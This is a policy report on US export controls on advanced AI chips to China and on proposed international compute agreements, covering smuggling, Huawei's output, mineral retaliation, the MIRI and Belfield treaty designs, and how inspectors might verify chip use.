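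The rules name countries by group. China, which here includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places. BIS applies this worldwide, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. A separate register, the Entity List, names individual firms, including Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures many of them.

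### How the rules have changed since 2022

The October 2022 rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover those versions. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

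In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let 18 close partners buy freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and the rest of its group shut out. According to the White House, a capped country could have doubled its allowance by signing a security arrangement with Washington. The rule offered China no similar way to gain access. Industry and several allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

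The next big change loosened the controls. BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same processing power but more memory. The newer B300 performs about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 54,000.

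BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the threshold at 21,000, with a further limit on memory speed. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips below the threshold from the United States to China case by case. It reviews applications for more powerful chips with a presumption of denial.

To sell H200s to China, an exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that H200 shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American users. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access.

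The latest rule made the controls stricter again. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, and they made heavy use of this. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews relaying a South China Morning Post report, put the foreign computing power available to them in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s.

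Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to qualifying American-owned companies are exempt.

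### Who makes the chips

An American ban works only if several other countries cooperate, because the United States designs the best AI chips but makes few of them. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the processors. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The processors are then packaged with high-bandwidth memory, mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese firms supply many of the other tools and materials.

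WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, estimates in *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* that Taiwan made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6%, the United States 3% and China 1%.

The United States has got these countries to join its controls partly by persuasion and partly by claiming authority over their products. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it began to require licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments passed their own rules, which formally apply to many destinations but mainly affect China.

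American restrictions reach Taiwan and South Korea more directly. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the right to control goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC and the Korean memory makers depend on American tools. The 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory therefore applied to SK Hynix and Samsung without a matching decision by the South Korean government.

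Five governments acting together could withhold nearly all new advanced chips from any country they chose. They would have more trouble blocking the use of anything already delivered, including older lithography machines that SMIC still uses.

### Can China end its exclusion?

The January 2026 rule excludes China by name, because China's government can't end the exclusion by changing its own policies. A Chinese company can apply for an H200 through an exporter, and BIS may approve it, but all the rule's conditions apply to the exporter and the buyer. If Beijing capped its largest training runs and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, BIS would still presume refusal for a B300.

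There are narrow exceptions for firms. A company on the Entity List can ask BIS to remove it. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign buyers it has been unable to check, and checks in China need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce. After the ministry allowed more checks, BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the list in August 2023. That comes close to a membership rule, because the penalty ended after Beijing did something specific. But the country-wide chip rules still apply to Chinese firms that leave the Unverified List. A firm could in principle escape those rules too by moving its headquarters and ownership out of China, which is not an option for a country.

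Beijing has won relief by bargaining instead. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These gains depend on who is in office. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, and a successor could tell them to slow down.

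### What China has

Because chips vary so much in power, researchers often count them in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. On that measure, *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

China's biggest data centres are also much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and then how many chips that would run. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the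 capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and weaker ones. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950 | B300 |
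| Its speed on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and even that depended partly on foreign parts. In 2024 TSMC turned out to have made about 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese front company, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies and the older 910B uses one. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026, which would take about 2.4 million dies. SMIC made some of them, but TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for all of these chips if few were faulty. A large part of the apparent growth of China's chip industry therefore came from a failure to enforce the ban.

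Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. About 510,000 would use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, 750,000 would use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, and only 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year and thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory.

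Smugglers have supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Court cases and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the remainder allows for undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

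Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some purchases are hardly hidden. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months as part of larger contracts. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

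### The case for denial

The controls aim to slow a rival, so it would be unfair to call them a failure just because China has not joined an agreement. A government that thinks a rival's AI could threaten it gains from each year of delay, whether or not the rival ever accepts limits. It doesn't have to negotiate, trust the other side's promises or inspect its data centres. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the policy's real target is the enormous computing power that advanced AI needs, so it is a mistake to judge the policy by its effects on the chip industry.

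By that standard, there is good evidence that the controls have worked on hardware. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, don't expect Chinese machines that could close this gap until after 2030, and think Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until then. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, a higher figure than Epoch AI's, and still put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's.

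The shortage also limits what China can offer other countries. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home. For now, a third country that Washington cuts off can't simply turn to Huawei.

It is harder to show that the controls have slowed Chinese AI itself. RAND judged in 2025 that Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones, despite the much larger gap in computing power. Defenders of the controls can answer that Chinese developers would have been further ahead with more chips, and that smuggling and rented computing power made up for part of the shortage. Both points are plausible, but nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls, so the policy's effect is difficult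 to measure.

Denying chips to China also leaves the denying country free to build whatever AI it likes. That is an advantage for a government that worries only about China, but a government that worries about dangerous AI wherever it is built deals with only part of the problem by slowing China.

### Does exclusion speed up China's own industry?

Critics say the controls push China to replace the chips it can't buy. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, points out that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force. It also suggests that scarcity drove Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which many of them then published. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the commercial version of this argument for years. In an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip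 sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

The H200 sales were a partial test of the argument, because Washington offered the chips and Beijing held back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that BIS had licensed more Chinese buyers by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. In August China let in a first batch for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong that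 month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Defenders of the controls can use this to argue, against Huang, that selling more chips to China would not have stopped it from pursuing self-sufficiency. China made that a national goal in 2015, long before the controls, and kept pursuing it even when it could have bought better chips than its own. But Beijing had also watched Washington tighten and loosen the rules for four years, and had good reason not to depend on a supplier that might cut it off again. If that is why it rejected the chips, the controls did encourage substitution, and a later promise of access will be a weaker incentive for China than it would have been in 2021.

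Chinese chips seem to have replaced Western ones more in running AI models than in training them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, suffered delays when it tried to train a model on Huawei chips, and that it still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware. But Hugging Face reported in October 2025 that some strong AI models in China had begun running on Chinese chips, and that developers had started to train a few on them too. According to Epoch AI, Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for the first stage of running a model, in which the chip processes the user's prompt.

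Prices may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At that price, it does less than a third as much computing per dollar as a B300, but moves data in and out of memory at the same rate per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model writes an answer, so Huawei's chips may be good value for that job but poor for training.

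In game theory models, an outsider that can supply itself loses less from a trade ban and is harder to persuade to join. China is moving toward supplying its own chips, but Huawei's output is still only 4% of Nvidia's. A chip ban would hurt China a great deal in 2026, and probably through 2030.

### Minerals and retaliation

China can also retaliate, because it refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its restrictions on memory and tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, some of which are used in the magnets in electric motors and missiles.

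These measures changed American policy. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to China to restart shipments of critical materials. That autumn, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and China responded with much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule until November 2026. China suspended its new rare-earth controls and its ban on the three minerals for about the same period.

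Supporters of the controls reply that China would suffer more than the United States if the two cut each other off completely. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Other countries can also open mines and refineries, but these take years to build, and in the meantime Beijing can do serious damage within weeks. The United States gave way on some chips in 2025 despite its stronger overall position in chips.

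Retaliation is a weaker argument for excluding countries by membership instead of by name. A group that refused chips to every non-member would invite the same response from China if China stayed out, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also import Chinese minerals. In the simulations of climate clubs, retaliation made small coalitions less stable. Each of the five governments that control the chip supply would have to decide whether to keep enforcing a ban while its own factories ran short of magnets.

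## Proposed compute agreements that exclude non-members

Several researchers have proposed agreements that would let China's government end the American chip controls by accepting limits on its own AI, which it can't do now. Members would sell chips to an outsider only once it joined or met a set standard. The plans reflect what their designers think would attract members, but no government has adopted any of them, so their appeal is untested.

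Most designers of these agreements borrow from nuclear arms control. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments have restricted whole industries before. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

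Scher acknowledges that AI differs from CFCs in market size. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of the treaty, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A company's stock-market value isn't directly comparable to an industry's sales, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times as large as the CFC industry was, with a wide margin of error. He also notes that many people don't yet see AI as dangerous and that its possible benefits are enormous.

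One difference works in a treaty's favour. Scher thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would have little reason to stay outside the treaty and build one, even without a trade ban, so the ban is meant for governments that don't believe it.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would stop every country from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones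 would need neither. Some developers had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To prevent secret training, members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. People could therefore use unmonitored chips for small training jobs, but breaking the ban with them would be very slow.

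That calculation holds only if methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the two-year job would take nine days. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI algorithms as well as the use of chips. Research helped the ozone treaty, by contrast, because every improvement in substitutes made it cheaper to obey.

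The draft sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to non-members. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which dates from about 2011. These include the main processors in nearly all modern phones and computers. If the coalition withheld these chips too, staying out would harm much more than a country's AI industry. In the game theory models, a treaty this demanding needs a penalty that large.

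Scher and colleagues say openly that access is meant to attract members, and they describe being able to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. The wording also suggests penalties beyond lost trade, which was the most that outsiders risked under the ozone treaty. The coalition could impose economic sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence and, as a last resort, disrupt its work by other means.

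Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the commentary suggests closing this option if necessary. A country that only wanted to run existing models would therefore lose fairly little by staying out. This weakens the incentive to join, but the ban would still affect mainly the countries the treaty is meant to reach, those that want to train models themselves.

### China's place in the MIRI draft

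China would be a founder of the treaty. It and the United States would be the first members of an executive council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Inspectors representing both countries would have to approve in writing every monitored training run in the coalition. This would give China far more power than it has in the ozone treaty, where it is one of 198 parties.

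Members with equal votes could still have unequal access to chipmaking equipment. Under the draft, any sale of this equipment, even between members, would need the council's consensus, because a country might join, build up its factories and then leave. Washington could therefore keep ASML's best machines out of China after China had joined. But Beijing could also block deliveries to factories in the United States, so Washington would be giving up the freedom those factories now have to buy the machines.

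Taiwan makes most AI chips but could not join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement could work for chip factories, but it would need Beijing's consent, which the Montreal Protocol's members failed to get for a formal decision on Taiwan in 1992.

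Every other country would at first join without a vote on the council, though the council could invite some of them to its discussions and might admit more members later. The designers want a small council so that it can act quickly, and they expect most governments to follow the two leading powers anyway. But Britain, France and India would be accepting limits that the United States and China could change without their consent. The laboratory experiments suggest that countries may be less willing to join on these terms, since players were readier to join a coalition when they had a say in its rules.

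Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version at a 2026 conference, with the same training limits and two founders. They still thought governments lacked the will to adopt it, and suggested starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

### Chips for countries with certified rules

A less drastic approach is to let countries buy chips if they regulate AI well. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI developed in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The import rule resembles the ozone negotiators' plan to restrict electronics made with CFCs, which the parties dropped partly because the CFC solvents left no trace in the finished products.

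In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found to be regulating their developers properly. Regulation could include risk assessments before the largest training runs, better protection against theft and reports on how data centres are used. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

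Members could keep making AI more powerful. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together. China could be a certified buyer of chips while its rivals pooled theirs to stay ahead. This would make the agreement easier for the United States to accept, but less like the ozone treaty, whose members were giving up the chemicals they refused to sell to non-members.

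Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record sales in a shared registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second phase would add audits, and the third would add security features inside the chips. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase. The earlier phases would strengthen the American-led controls even if the last one never happened, so Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the offer of membership might never come.

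Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger at the controls and fears of espionage. The countries that control the supply chain are all American allies or partners, so they could run the agreement by themselves. If China later met the agency's standards, members could reassess it.

He argues that this is a better deal for China than controls that cut off all access to advanced chips. That argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because BIS now considers some sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Certification would still be an improvement if it replaced decisions on each shipment with a rule. But China's rivals would decide whether China had passed, so China could end its exclusion by its own efforts only if the agency published exact criteria and had to certify any country that met them.

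Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could look as unfair as the NPT, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids others from getting them. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers of chips, to resent losing access if they don't regulate AI as the agreement requires.

### Starting without Washington or Beijing

Another proposal is for an agreement among middle powers, countries with real influence but no chance of winning a race to superintelligence. They would accept inspection rules like MIRI's and try to get the superpowers to join. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the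 research as an imminent armed attack and claim the right to self-defense.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. By rough calculation, the European Union and India would together meet both thresholds. The designers chose thresholds that countries could reach without either superpower but that were high enough for the agreement to put some pressure on both.

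The proposed threshold is low compared with the ozone treaty's two thirds of world consumption, and retaliation broke up a larger coalition in Hagen and Schneider's climate simulations. Neither of the proposed figures measures control over chips. A coalition of the European Union and India would include ASML, but not the factories that make most AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do much more damage to an outsider's chip supply, yet they have less than 3% of the world's people. A threshold based on chip production would be closer to the ozone negotiators' approach.

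The restriction on AI services could hurt American and Chinese companies by closing large markets to them. It would also hurt members, whose firms would lose access to the best available models. A country that refused refrigerators from non-members could buy similar ones elsewhere, but middle powers have few alternatives as good as the leading AI systems. Businesses in member countries would press hard for exceptions.

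The designers hope for a tipping point. If one superpower joined, the other would be isolated from its rival as well as from everyone else. They stress that this has to happen early, because a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage within a few years might tolerate even a complete embargo until then.

### Access instead of money

The table sets the three plans beside the ozone treaty.

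| Agreement | Members give up | Outsiders lose | Who decides | How China enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, some AI research, secrecy about chip clusters | AI chips, chipmaking tools and possibly other advanced chips | The United States and China, each with a veto | As a founder |
| Belfield | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | An agency probably made up of American allies at first | By meeting the agency's standards |
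| Middle-power agreement | Dangerous AI research outside the inspection rules | AI hardware and software, and sales of AI services to members | Members, using penalties they agree in advance | By accepting rules that others wrote |
| Montreal Protocol | The controlled chemicals, on a schedule | Trade in the chemicals and some products | All parties | As an Article 5 party, with later deadlines and money |

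The ozone treaty is the only one of the four with a large fund to pay for compliance. The others rely mainly on access to computing, though Scher and colleagues also mention security and the use of AI infrastructure as reasons to join. Belfield's agency would have a duty to share the benefits of AI as well as to prevent harm.

Using access to chips as the reward for joining appeals to members because customers pay for chips, whereas donors had to pay into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. But losing access is also the penalty for staying out, so neither the reward nor the penalty would have much effect on a country that made its own chips. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, could win over a country that the trade ban barely hurt.

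Access to chips is also a poor offer to a country that can't afford them. Free or subsidised time in members' data centres would be more useful, and would keep the hardware where inspectors could monitor it. China, which has its own AI companies and military, would find rented computing a much less attractive substitute for chips.

### China's own proposals

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, WAICO aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims include no limit on computing and no penalty for countries that don't join.

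The organisation's founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as part of a push to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. China presents the organisation as compatible with the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

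President Xi Jinping described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, and promised people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The courses are a modest counterpart to the technical help that the ozone fund provides. China currently has few chips to spare for other countries.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies or unilateral measures to disrupt the supply chain. Beijing could cite it against Belfield's agreement as easily as against the American controls. It would find it harder to object to a coalition it had helped found, although the MIRI draft would still have China deny chips to poorer countries that stayed out.

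WAICO could also become a rival source of support for countries that a Western-led agreement excluded. Indonesia and Brazil, for example, already face American chip restrictions. If they had to choose between the two groups, American chips would be worth more to them today than Chinese training courses, though that could change if Huawei had enough chips to export.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

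During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

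The United States and China scheduled their next exchange for November. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American officials would prioritize superintelligence in talks with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He hoped to set up a channel for risk alerts and compare standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Like the Vienna Convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol, these plans require no cuts but could give governments a place to negotiate them. Shared testing standards could help, because governments would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous before they could limit it. But neither government's September statement mentions limits on training or chip sales, and Washington tightened its chip controls again in November.

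### Giving up a lead

Scher and colleagues admit that joining MIRI's coalition would mean the United States giving up its lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the country should compete hard to stay ahead. In his view, a comfortable lead would give its developers time to work on safety, and Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

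In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think this strategy relies on too many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while it still could, then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that did only bearable damage. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. They don't think China is clearly racing for superintelligence yet, but warn that it may start if it believes the United States is racing.

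This disagreement is partly about how much a lead in AI matters. Coming second might be disastrous if the first country to build superintelligence could control it, but if nobody could control it, the winner would be no safer than the loser. Scher and colleagues hold the second view, and estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if American developers paused. On those assumptions, a treaty would not require the United States to give up much, but a president who thought the winner could control superintelligence would see the same treaty as surrender.

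Beijing could see MIRI's draft agreement as surrender too. The draft limits training runs but lets countries keep their chips, and the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the agreement collapsed, American developers could quickly start much larger training runs. The council could limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, but that would preserve the gap.

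The ozone treaty gave developing countries a grace period before their limits began, and China could ask for a similar one to build data centres. But the extra refrigerators India gained during its grace period did not threaten anyone's security, while the US government would probably see several years of fast growth in Chinese computing as a reason not to sign.

### Would access last?

American chip rules have kept changing for four years, so Chinese officials would want to know that a future US president could not take away what the treaty had promised.

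MIRI's draft protects chip trade between members less than its presumption of approval implies. The technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and either founder, the United States or China, can veto its decisions. Read literally, the text would let the United States block a shipment from Nvidia to a Chinese company even if China had followed every rule. China could retaliate by blocking shipments to American companies. Since the United States buys most of the world's AI chips, that would be a serious threat, and fear of it might protect trade in both directions. But a single dispute could also halt deliveries to both countries.

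Belfield points out that AI chips are hard to stockpile because new ones make them obsolete within a few years. This keeps the threat of exclusion effective for longer, but it also gives China a reason never to depend on chips that other countries could withhold. China would probably keep subsidising Huawei after joining an agreement. Under MIRI's draft, it could do so only if inspectors monitored the factories, since unmonitored factories would have to stop making AI chips.

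The other members would worry that China might buy chips for several years and then leave. North Korea did something similar with nuclear technology, staying in the NPT until it was close to having a bomb. The strict rule on chipmaking tools addresses part of this problem, because factories would be useful to a departing member for much longer than chips would. Concentrating chips in known places would also make it easier for other governments to disable them if a country broke away. But a government might well refuse to gather its most valuable computers where a rival could easily find them.

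### Strengthening a competitor

Rich countries could pay Chinese factories to stop using CFCs without making China more dangerous, but members of a compute agreement would be supplying hardware that also has military uses. They might accept China's promise not to train superintelligence and still not want to help the Chinese military run its existing AI.

Inspections would not fully settle concerns about China's military use of chips. MIRI's draft forbids large training runs but not military use, and it allows for inspectors to have less physical access to facilities that matter to national security. Members could sell China less powerful chips or rent it computing power in other countries, but then China would not have joined on equal terms.

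The draft also allows for remote switches, which would let the council disable chips if nobody could verify how their owner was using them. Since the council normally acts by consensus, China would have to agree before anyone switched off its chips, unless the council had delegated that power in advance. If Washington could act alone, American officials would be more willing to sell chips, but Chinese officials would be much less willing to buy them. None of the proposals resolves this conflict.

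Members would accept the risk of selling China more chips in exchange for inspections. Without an agreement, China would still have its own chips and any it could smuggle in, and nobody would inspect them. Whether inspections are worth the risk depends on how well they would work.

### Checking what chips are doing

Unlike CFC-11, AI training leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to find the data centres and then work out what the chips inside were doing.

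Large data centres are easy to find because of their physical size and because they draw as much electricity as a town. Scher and colleagues think governments could readily find sites with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, but the limit they propose is 16. To find the small sites, they would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and police, so enforcement would depend on each government searching its own territory honestly.

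Even an honest government can struggle to enforce a compute agreement within its own borders. Between 2013 and 2017, local officials in the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A local government could have similar reasons to shield a successful AI company. China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, since international inspectors already work there alongside Chinese agencies. Chips would be harder to inspect, though, because a few dozen of them could be kept in far more places than there are nuclear plants.

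Finding a chip is easier than identifying what it is doing. Electricity readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers got that result with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people trying to hide their work.

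MIRI's draft would therefore put inspectors inside the data centres. They could rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and check that the results matched. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would obstruct large training runs, which exchange huge amounts of data between groups, but barely affect finished models, which can answer questions while exchanging very little. Scher says this research is at an early stage, and that better methods of training across distant sites could defeat the limit on connections. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn those chips off.

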